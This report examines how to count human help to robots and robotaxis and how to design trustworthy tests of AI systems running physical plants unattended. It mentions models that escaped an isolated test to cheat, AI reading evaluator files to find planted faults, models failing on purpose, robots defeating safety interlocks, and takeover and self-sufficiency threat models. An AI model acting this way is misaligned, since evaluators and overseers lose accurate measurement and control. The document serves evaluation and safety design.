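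Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The scores therefore measure what the robots did without help, although people prepared the homes before each trial by scattering toys and rumpling beds. If the outcomes of two trials in the same home have a correlation of 0.1, a 95% interval for the overall success rate is about 49% to 64%.

The low score for toys partly reflects the length of the job. If success with each toy were independent of the others, a 40% chance of clearing all 14 toys would mean about a 94% chance of success with each one. A person who picked up the one or two toys left behind could raise the score considerably with very little work.

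The previous version of Figure's model needed training data from the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the new version matched the previous version's success rate at a single familiar site with half as much data for each chore. This is good evidence that broad training can replace some of the training a robot needs for each new building. However, the experiment isolated the effect of Index, so it doesn't show whether corrections made in one home would help in another. It also covered only ordinary homes, and none of the chores involved damaged equipment.

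### Four measures of help

No single number describes how much a robot depends on people. Four are in common use or easy to calculate:

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | Acts of help divided by hours of operation | A brief hint counts as much as an hour's rescue |
| Human minutes per job | All human time divided by jobs completed | One long rescue looks like many short ones |
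| Robots per operator | Robots in service divided by operators on duty | Operators may be idle or overloaded |
| Time to first intervention | How long a robot works before it first needs help | The help may take a minute or a day |

Suppose a company has 100 robots, and each asks for three minutes of help twice an hour. Each robot then works without help for 54 minutes of every hour, so the company can truthfully describe it as autonomous 90% of the time. The total amount of help is

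$$100 \times 2 \times 3 = 600 \text{ minutes per hour},$$

which keeps ten operators fully busy. Since requests would sometimes arrive together, the company would need more than ten to avoid delays. Even ten desks, staffed around the clock, would take 42 people working 40 hours a week.

Each robot runs for an average of 27 minutes between requests. If requests arrive at random and robots can't continue without an answer, half the fleet would stop within about 19 minutes of the operators leaving, and only about one robot would still be working after two hours.

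A different fleet could also be 90% autonomous but need one 2.4-hour rescue per robot each day. It would occupy the same number of people, but its robots would run an average of 21.6 hours before stopping. The percentage of autonomous time therefore doesn't indicate how long a site could run unattended.

The fleet might also keep running if an AI model answered the robots' requests for help. Much remote help consists of looking at camera images and suggesting what to do next. The experiments in which language models supervised MolmoAct were an early test of that skill. It would be harder for a model to replace an operator who had to steer the robot through a precise movement, and software couldn't replace someone who had to come and pick the robot up. An evaluator should therefore record what kind of help each robot needed and how long the help took.

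### What robotaxi companies disclose

The best public record of remote help covers robotaxis, largely because a US senator asked companies about it. In February 2026, Edward Markey wrote to seven developers of driverless cars or trucks to ask how often people assist the vehicles and how often this changes a vehicle's plan. None gave a rate in its published reply. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies. Waymo called its figures trade secrets, and May Mobility argued that the numbers would be misleading without a standard definition.

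The companies' letters show why definitions matter:

| Company | Most that a remote person can do | Information about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | It varies |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Constantly changing |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Shares of requests by type |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | None |
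| Waymo | Suggest a path, or move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Requests per mile have fallen |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | None |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Motional wrote that it has no "remote assistance operators", then described staff who approve or suggest paths when a car requests help. Both companies distinguish advice from driving, which matters for safety because delayed video is much more dangerous when a remote operator is steering than when one is advising. But advice still counts as an intervention when measuring how much a car depends on human help, if the car can't continue without it.

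Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers, so counting requests would make the cars look far more dependent on human help than counting only the answers they needed. An operator could find out which answers were necessary by withholding a random sample of them, where this was safe, and recording how often the car resolved the situation on its own.

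Waymo did disclose enough to estimate the human time per trip. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, and its letter reports more than 400,000 paid trips a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so the agents' time comes to at most

$$\frac{70 \times 168 \times 60}{400{,}000} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes per trip}.$$

The actual time spent helping must be lower, because agents spend part of each shift waiting for requests.

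The number of cars per agent is less clear. Waymo has more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each agent on duty, but they aren't all on the road at once. The fleet covers 4 million miles a week. If the cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 would be moving at a time, or 17 per agent.

Human Progress argues that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the cars handled the vast majority of situations themselves. This is a sound reply to the suspicion that people secretly steer the cars, even at 17 cars per agent, but it doesn't show what would happen without the agents. Human Progress also notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. Where such a rule applies, the number of cars per operator may reflect the law more than the technology.

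The companies' plans for a lost connection better show what the cars do without help. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional may send someone to the car if remote staff can't solve the problem. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can make fewer robotaxis available, so a shortage of human help can already limit its service.

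Current rules mostly concern safety. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and California sets training requirements for remote staff. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey accuses the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency". His office announced plans for a law that would set standards for operators' location, qualifications and connection delays, and require more reporting. It also noted that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. If a car follows bad advice, a remote operator can cause a failure as well as prevent one, and a count of interventions would not distinguish harmful interventions from helpful ones.

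### Help that nobody counts

Waymo's 70 agents are a small part of the workforce that keeps its cars running. Its letter also lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, staff who prepare the cars for passengers, and security guards. The estimate of 1.8 minutes per trip does not include any of this work, but the service would stop without it.

Measures of human help can also miss supervision. For its training runs, *Mulligan* measured the share of time a person controlled the robot, but an operator watched every attempt. Suppose each of 1,000 attempts lasts two minutes and the operator steers for 10% of that time. A log of interventions would record 200 minutes of help, although the operator worked for 2,000. If people are unwilling to leave the robot unattended, 2,000 minutes is the right figure.

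Remote operators sometimes help before a robot gets stuck. 1X is selling a home robot, NEO, for $20,000, and owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated chores. A log that records only rescues would omit this help. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, argues that buyers must count it when they assess how autonomous the robot is and what it costs.

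*Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting standard that would cover most of these cases. Developers would log when each intervention started, how long it took, why it happened, and whether the robot then resumed work by itself. They would report corrections, rescues, resets and teaching separately, and break down a robot's downtime into charging, repair, resets, software faults and safety stops. A developer who claimed that a robot ran for 24 hours would also have to report who rescued it and why it stopped.

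Measuring remote and physical help separately would give a different picture of the 100-robot fleet as it improves. Suppose each robot also needs 20 minutes a day of cleaning, charging and repair by someone on site. The fleet then needs 240 hours of remote help and 33 hours of physical help a day. If better software cut requests for remote help to a tenth, that help would fall to 24 hours a day, and the robots would be autonomous 99% of the time by the company's measure. Most of the remaining human work would then be physical, as with driverless trucks.

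### When a falling rate can be extrapolated

A falling intervention rate is still useful evidence. It comes from real work, a company can record it cheaply, and it helps track how many people a fleet needs. That number matters for the hired-hands objection even if it never reaches zero. It is harder to judge how long the trend will continue.

The trend is only meaningful if the work and the operators' habits stay roughly constant. A company can lower its intervention rate by giving its robots easier jobs, and its rate may rise after it expands to a new city even if its software is improving. Operators also differ in when they step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to intervene when it stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Some of those interventions were probably unnecessary, so a more patient operator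 could have produced a lower rate with the same robot. *AutoIntervene* found that people may also keep control for longer than the robot needs, which inflates the human minutes.

Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. These shares don't show how much the total changed. It fell by almost 90% if the number of other requests stayed constant, but it may not have fallen at all if that number grew.

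More corrections don't fix every cause of failure. In *HELP* (2026), a robot's success at opening a refrigerator levelled off at 80%, probably because of the camera's position and the robot's mechanical design. In *I3L*, help with opening a drawer and picking up the first piece of bread declined, but help with a second, smaller piece persisted. An evaluator should forecast each cause of failure separately, because the average amount of help can keep falling while one problem that would stop an unattended robot stays the same.

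Even a smooth trend can support very different forecasts. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) used corrections to guide an existing policy on four tasks. Average success rose from 69% to 78.5% after ten episodes of corrections per task, then to 83.5%, 87%, 89% and 90.5% as the number of episodes rose to 50 in steps of ten. Two simple curves fit these last five results to within 1.5 percentage points, where $n$ is the number of episodes per task:

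$$S_1 = 93 - 24 \times 0.636^{\,n/10}, \qquad S_2 = 100 - 9.5\sqrt{\frac{50}{n}}.$$

The first curve levels off at 93%, while the second keeps rising, reaching 99% after about 4,500 episodes and 99.9% after about 450,000. Both predict a success rate of 91% to 92% at 60 episodes, so a modest extrapolation is fairly safe. The existing results can't show which curve is right at 4,500 episodes.

Unattended operation usually requires a much longer extrapolation. If a robot now averages 27 minutes between requests for help, its request rate would have to fall by a factor of 4,800, or slightly more than 12 halvings, for it to average 90 days. Even then, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through any particular 90 days without a request. A fleet could tolerate some stopped robots if the others could rescue them, but a record of human rescues is no evidence that they can. An evaluator would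 have to remove the human operators to find out.

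## How to test unattended physical work credibly

None of the public trials in data centres, mines, power grids or factories removed the people and left the repairs to an AI system. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) found few reliable tests of any kind for AI systems with physical bodies.

An evaluator could build a better test from existing parts. The design below combines such parts, but nobody has run it as a whole. It takes hidden faults from military maintenance trials, a timed run without people from the US Navy, teleoperators from RoboDojo and random assignment from a biology experiment. The calculations of how long to run the test, and most of the standards of evidence, have no similar record of use and deserve more suspicion.

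### The claim and the boundary

People often cite evidence for a modest claim in support of a much stronger one. Evaluators should therefore start by writing down which claim they are testing: that AI helps unskilled people operate robots, does physical jobs through a robot without help, keeps a facility running unattended, or sustains the facility's whole supply chain. Most of the steps below concern the unattended facility.

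That claim needs a duration and a minimum output, such as 90% of normal cooling for 90 days. It also needs a boundary, because a site that receives electricity, water and data from outside still depends on people elsewhere. The AI model may also run in another data centre, where technicians change the pumps. Such dependence is acceptable in a test of one site, provided the evaluator lists everything that crosses that boundary. A stricter test would run the model on computers inside the boundary, so that a cooling failure would threaten the AI system as well as the plant.

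### Jobs from maintenance logs

Most records of robot work cover jobs that somebody chose because a robot could do them. Epoch AI describes industrial robots as programmed for a specific task in a controlled environment. To avoid this selection bias, the evaluator should draw jobs from a year or more of work orders at ordinary plants, regardless of whether they suit a robot. Work orders omit some jobs, since few technicians write one for tightening a dripping fitting, so an observer should also follow the crews for a few weeks.

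This way of sampling jobs has a precedent in the US Department of Defense's *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1973), a standard for checking how quickly technicians could repair new military equipment. Under its sampling rules, the more often a part fails, the more often it appears in the test. The buyer separately adds "special" tasks that need unusual skills or equipment. A British defence manual from SaRS, a society of safety and reliability engineers, sets out similar test plans with their sample sizes.

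Sampling by frequency alone would miss too much. A job that arises once in every 2,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100. The evaluator should test more of the rare and serious jobs than their frequency justifies, then correct for this in the average:

$$\hat{S} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the real share of jobs in group $h$ and $\hat{p}_h$ is the success rate in the sample from that group.

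Serious jobs also need a separate score. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) explains the problem with combining everything into one number. A common method multiplies ratings for a failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A rare catastrophe that is easy to detect can then score $10 \times 1 \times 1 = 10$, the same as a rare, trivial failure that is hard to detect ($1 \times 1 \times 10$).

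### Hidden faults at unfamiliar sites

Natural faults make the best test, because nobody has picked them to suit the robot. The Department of Defense also prefers them, provided enough will occur. A 90-day trial may produce too few, so the evaluator has to plant some.

The 1973 standard has sensible rules for planting faults. The test team chooses the faults just before the trial and checks that the equipment works normally before planting them. The technician must not watch the setup, and a planted part has to look as though it failed naturally. The team also keeps spare parts and tools out of sight, since a new pump beside the cabinet would reveal the diagnosis.

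An AI system has more ways than a technician to find out which faults were planted. It might read door records, security camera footage, purchase orders or the evaluator's files. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recounts how OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test in July 2026 and obtained information that helped them cheat. The evaluator should keep the list of planted faults on paper, or on a computer with no connection to the site.

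The faults in a test also have to require a repair. In April 2021, a small flying robot called Bumble investigated a simulated rise in carbon dioxide on the International Space Station. NASA's *Meet ISAAC, Integrating Robots with the Space Stations of the Future* reports that it found an "astronaut sock" blocking a vent, and ExecutiveGov (2021) reports that it then asked for help. The sock was a printed picture, so this was a reasonable test of navigation and detection, but it couldn't show whether Bumble could clear a vent.

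The sites and equipment should be absent from the training data, to test transfer. Many sites with a few faults each would give more information than a few sites with many faults each. Teams should get the manuals and several days for their robots to map the building, as a new technician would. Worn parts, drifting sensors and blocked views would also be useful here, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends making them routine test conditions.

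After each job, the evaluator should measure the result with instruments that the AI system can't alter. The survey *Physical AI* warns that a plausible plan or video doesn't establish that a robot succeeded. For a pump, the evaluator would measure pressure, flow and vibration straight after the repair and again a month later, because a badly aligned pump can run well on its first day.

### The strongest system and three comparisons

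A robot may fail only because it has a poor gripper or a badly chosen control interface. Ando argues for evaluating a model together with its policy, robot, site and workers. A dangerous-capability evaluation should also look for the strongest combination of these. Several teams could each assemble a combination, with a stated budget and time to practise on spare equipment, and a large prize would encourage them to try hard.

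The test also needs to make some allowance for slow models. Anthropic could pause its simulator between commands, but a real plant keeps running, so the evaluator could run some jobs on an idle coolant loop, where a delay does no harm. Comparing the results with those from a working loop would show how much speed matters.

Some teams should also be allowed to alter the plant. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee suggests that giving machines bigger knobs could make up for clumsy robotic hands. Results from altered and unaltered plants should stay separate, because they support different claims.

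Three comparisons would make the scores easier to interpret:

| Comparison | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A human crew confined to the site | Whether anyone could do the work with these tools and spares |
| Teleoperators using the same robots | Whether the robots or their control set the limit |
| A similar plant with no maintenance | How long the equipment lasts by itself |

The human crew should have the same restrictions as the AI system, with no deliveries and no visiting contractors. Crews normally call in a crane or a specialist when they need one. If a human crew under these restrictions can't replace a large chiller, the AI system's failure to replace it is hardly evidence about AI.

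### Taking the people away

The trial should begin with people available to help, so that the evaluator can record the kind, length and cause of each intervention. Kolhar recommends reviewing every intervention for signs of where a policy is weak. The trial must then continue without help, because a falling intervention rate can't show how the system performs when nobody intervenes.

The U.S. Navy (2024) reports that in its tests, six engine systems for future crewless ships each ran for 720 hours, or 30 days, without human intervention or maintenance. Congress had required the tests before the Navy could start developing large crewless vessels. An AI evaluation could copy the fixed duration, the ban on intervention and maintenance, and the link to a later decision.

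The results are evidence of the engines' durability rather than of automated maintenance, since no machine repaired them either. They also show that a month is too short to test maintenance on equipment like this. Testing of the last engine lasted from 19 June to 5 September, far longer than 30 days, and the Navy's announcement doesn't explain the difference. Evaluators should publish every interrupted run, because an unreliable plant will eventually run for 30 days without interruption if it has enough attempts.

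How long should an AI trial last? Let $S_0(t)$ be the chance that a plant still works after time $t$ with no maintenance. If $k$ independent plants with an AI system in charge all survive, the chance that they would have done so anyway is

$$S_0(t)^k.$$

The evaluator should want the chance of equipment surviving the test without maintenance to be below 5%. The machine with 20 essential components in the earlier decay example has a 42% chance of lasting 90 days by itself, so one survival means little. A test of one machine would have to run for about 312 days to bring that chance below 5%. A 90-day test of four machines would also be enough if all four survived, since $0.42^4$ is about 3%. Another option is a 78-day test of one machine fitted with parts that fail four times as often.

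Passing this test would show that the repairs made a difference, but not that the plant could survive another year. The test also doesn't suit every kind of equipment. In its underwater data centre, Microsoft simply took failed servers offline, and it expected all the servers in a hall run this way to be replaced about once every five years. For servers, the evaluator would learn more by tracking lost computing capacity than by waiting for the hall to stop.

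Safety staff still have to watch for danger. They should be able to stop the plant but not advise the AI system or repair anything, and stopping the plant should end the unattended run.

### Interlocks and stopping rules

An AI system in charge of pumps, valves and robots for months could injure someone or wreck the plant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends interlocks and emergency stops that work even if the model, the network or the coordinating software fails. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the AI system commands, and a switch on the gate can cut power to the robots when a person walks in.

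A robot that can replace a pump can probably also unbolt a relief valve, so the evaluator should put the most important interlocks outside the robots' reach and end the trial if a robot tries to get at them. Other reasons to end the trial should include an injury, a release of hazardous fluid, a person inside the fence, and an attempt to reach an outside network without permission.

If a safety device installed only for the test rescues the AI system from a mistake, the rescue counts as an intervention. A rescue by the plant's ordinary interlocks doesn't count, since they would be there anyway.

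Evaluators should score safety and skill separately. A buyer should reject a robot that floods a room while changing a pump. But the robot has still changed the pump, and an attacker or a misaligned AI system might not care about the flood. If the evaluator recorded only a failure, the test would understate the danger.

### A plant with 2,000 jobs a year

An invented example shows how misleading an average score can be. A plant has 2,000 maintenance jobs a year, and an AI system with robots gets these results:

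| Type of job | Jobs a year | Success rate | Completed | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,400 (70%) | 98% | 1,372 | 28 |
| Harder | 500 (25%) | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Rare | 100 (5%) | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| All | 2,000 | 84% | 1,672 | 328 |

A company could honestly advertise the 98%, but after 90 days the plant's owner would find about 81 jobs undone, each leaving a broken machine, a missing spare or an unrepaired leak.

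If the system could try each job three times, and the tries were independent, it would fail only 32 of the harder jobs and almost none of the common ones. The average would rise to 93%. It would still fail all 100 rare jobs, because it can't do them at all.

Suppose that one in 50 of the rare jobs would stop the whole plant if nobody did it, and that no other undone job would. That means two fatal faults a year on average. If they arrive at random, the chance of avoiding one for $t$ years is

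$$e^{-2t},$$

which is 61% for 90 days, 14% for a year and 2% for two years. Improving the common jobs from 98% to 100% would raise the overall score to 85% without changing these chances. Learning to do half of the rare jobs, including half of the fatal ones, would raise the score only slightly more, to 86%, but the chance of surviving a year would rise from 14% to 37%.

Rare jobs aren't always serious. If these 100 were repainting pipes and replacing signs, the same system might keep the plant running for years. The evaluator therefore has to estimate what would happen if each job were left undone, using engineers' judgement and the faults that stop the unmaintained plant.

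### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Rule-in evidence | Rule-out evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps unskilled people operate robots | Novices with AI complete clearly more jobs than novices without it | A trial precise enough to exclude any benefit that matters |
| AI does physical jobs without help | Success on hidden faults in unfamiliar equipment | The strongest systems keep failing where teleoperators succeed with the same robots |
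| AI keeps a facility running unattended | Sealed plants last the stated time and similar plants without maintenance don't | Essential jobs that no system can do arise too often for the plant to last |
| AI sustains and expands its supply chain | Every link runs without people and replaces its own equipment | An essential link needs people and has no workable substitute |

The best template for testing how much AI helps novices comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which one group could use language models and the other only the internet. Participants had to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without.

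This is weaker evidence of no benefit than it seems. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled novices' chances. The work was so hard that few people in either group finished. A trial with robots should choose jobs that perhaps a third of novices can complete without AI, so that the two groups' results have room to differ. It should also have far more participants than Anthropic's Project Fetch, which had two teams.

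Written answers wouldn't adequately replace a physical test. CSIS contrasts the laboratory trial with a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A novice with a good plan for changing a pump could similarly get stuck at the first seized clamp.

When an AI does a job through a robot, one clean success shows that the job is possible, but not that the system is reliable. Ruling the job out takes more evidence, because a system that fails 30 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 10%. At that rate, if failed attempts do no harm, it could keep trying and succeed after about ten attempts on average. The evaluator therefore has to record whether failures damage the equipment. If people controlling the same robot remotely also fail, the result rules out only that robot.

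The strength of the evidence against unattended operation depends heavily on how long the system must run the plant. In the example above, the AI system never completed a rare job, yet it had a 61% chance of keeping the plant running for 90 days. If it learned nothing over five years, its chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 20,000.

Self-sufficiency across a complete supply chain is harder to prove than to disprove, because proving it would require every link to work, while one missing link is enough to disprove it for now. With other capabilities, it is usually easier to show that they exist than that they don't.

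### Two existing sets of criteria

CSIS recommends that dangerous-capability evaluations report the harmful outcome; the actor and what they already have; the bottleneck that AI removes; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise; the human interventions and physical constraints that remain; and any benefit to defenders.

These measures would improve most of the robot results published so far. Suppose someone wants to keep an illegal data centre running after its technicians leave. The operator already has the building and spare parts, and mainly lacks people to do repairs. A report might find that AI can do most of the repairs but that someone still has to bring diesel for the generators every two weeks. Authorities could act on that finding much more easily than on an 84% success rate.

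CSIS's measures specify what to report but not how long a test should last, how to count help or what result should cause concern. They are also better suited to a human actor who gains something from AI than to an AI population trying to do without people.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) offers numerical criteria. A system achieves *maintenance closure* if it keeps a set share of its original performance for a set time while its environment changes and no person fixes it. The default is 80% for seven days. It achieves *expansion closure* if it finds and installs a new kind of tool, performs significantly better with it, and loses the improvement when the evaluator takes the tool away.

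Ruling out human fixes and stating the time and tolerance in advance are both valuable. But the changes Chojecki has in mind are to software, such as a redesigned website or an updated code library, and physical ability is optional at every level, including the one labelled full artificial general intelligence. For machinery, the default duration would make the test far too easy, since the Navy's engines ran for more than four times as long with no maintainer. A physical version should base its duration on how long the plant runs without maintenance, and include corrosion, worn seals and replacement parts that don't quite match.

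The best idea in the proposal is to take the new tool away. If robots built a gripper that let them loosen seized bolts, the evaluator could remove it and see whether they got stuck again. This would establish what caused the improvement, but it wouldn't show that the robots could expand their industry, because the gripper's motors might have come from the storeroom. To measure expansion, the evaluator would have to compare how much equipment the system makes from stated raw materials with how much wears out in the same period.

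### Cheaper warning signs

A full trial would be too expensive to repeat every month, so evaluators need a cheaper way to tell when one is due. Data centres already record who enters each hall, and could report the longest period without a visitor, along with the equipment's condition at the end of it, at almost no cost. An increase in that period would suggest that a trial is due if the amount of spare equipment had stayed the same.

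A bench test could show whether one robot can replace a worn elbow motor in another. An unattended site needs this ability because its robots will break too. A laboratory could also keep a set of unfamiliar, dirty equipment and give the newest AI systems the jobs that teleoperators can do on it. If the systems completed more than a share agreed in advance, perhaps half, on the first try, a longer trial would follow.

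Changes in who makes the decisions also matter. According to Maintworld's *The Last Technician*, many robotic maintenance projects stall at collecting data, and people still decide what to do with it. A plant that let an AI system choose the repair, order the part and approve the result would have moved past that point, even if a person still made the repair.

Evaluators could track how many people the AI population still needs across the whole supply chain. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra says this number matters most once it falls to thousands or hundreds. Lee would rather watch humanoid robots, because he expects specialised machines to leave some work for people. Evaluators could also look for signs that AI systems are taking steps towards self-sufficiency. Cotra suggests this because she expects a model that tried to take over soon to take such steps.

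Early performance is a poor guide to when a system will become highly reliable. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict well how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

### Objections

Physical trials can be expensive and dangerous. *Physical AI* notes that damage, resets, human assistance and idle equipment all add to their cost. Evaluators could reduce both the cost and the danger by testing in stages. They would start with pumps on a bench, then use an empty hall with electric heaters in place of servers. Only systems that did well in these stages would go on to a 90-day trial at a sealed working site.

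Governments might pay for a shared site. CSIS wants the US Congress to fund secure ranges for testing cyberattacks and controlled facilities for biology, and a maintenance range would serve the same purpose. It also cautions that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce the real world, so reports of the results should state the tests' limits. European law may also be an obstacle. Perlo and colleagues quote an EU rule that a machine must not act beyond its defined task and space, which is hard to reconcile with open-ended repair.

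A model might also fail on purpose, which would weaken rule-out evidence. Rule-in evidence isn't affected, since a model can't pretend to have fixed a pump if the evaluator controls the instruments. Planting faults during ordinary paid work would make the test harder to recognise, and comparing models from different developers might expose one that did suspiciously badly, but neither method is conclusive. The safest rule-out evidence is a physical limit that the model can't influence, such as a robot too weak to lift the pump even when a skilled teleoperator controls it.

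That kind of evidence goes out of date when someone builds a stronger robot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that an AI system may gain new tools after an evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. AI itself may improve even faster than robots. If general-purpose models kept doubling their performance at controlling robot arms every 54 days, as they did between July and October 2026, a system would be more than one and a half doublings out of date by the end of a 90-day trial.

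Every rule-out finding should therefore carry an expiry date and a reason for each failure. The evaluator should repeat a job when a stronger arm goes on sale if the old one was too weak, or when a new model is released if the old one chose the wrong repair. Retesting only the failed jobs would be much cheaper than starting again, but the evaluator should also repeat a few jobs that succeeded, in case an update has broken something.

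The objection that AI might design its own machines, such as the self-replicating ones that Cotra imagines, is harder to answer because no trial with today's robots could rule that out. The evaluator can test a modest version by giving an AI system a workshop, a job that its robots can't do and a few months to build something that can. Failure would be evidence against quick improvisation with ordinary tools, but not against much more capable systems inventing a new technology.

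Finally, researchers can't remove the people from every mine, chip factory and power station, so they can test individual links in the supply chain instead, starting with those that look hardest to automate. Chip factories are a good candidate, because Lee doubts that textbooks would be enough to restart them quickly. An evaluator could test this on a small scale by giving an AI system a retired production line, the manuals and blank wafers, and requiring it to produce working chips without help from anyone who had worked there.

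Success on that line would remove one reason to think AI still needs people. It wouldn't show that AI is self-sufficient, because each link could pass its own test while relying on parts from a link that nobody had tested. The evaluator would need to list what every link consumes and trace each item to its source. A failure would show more conclusively that AI still needs people, but only until an AI system learned the process or found another way to make chips.
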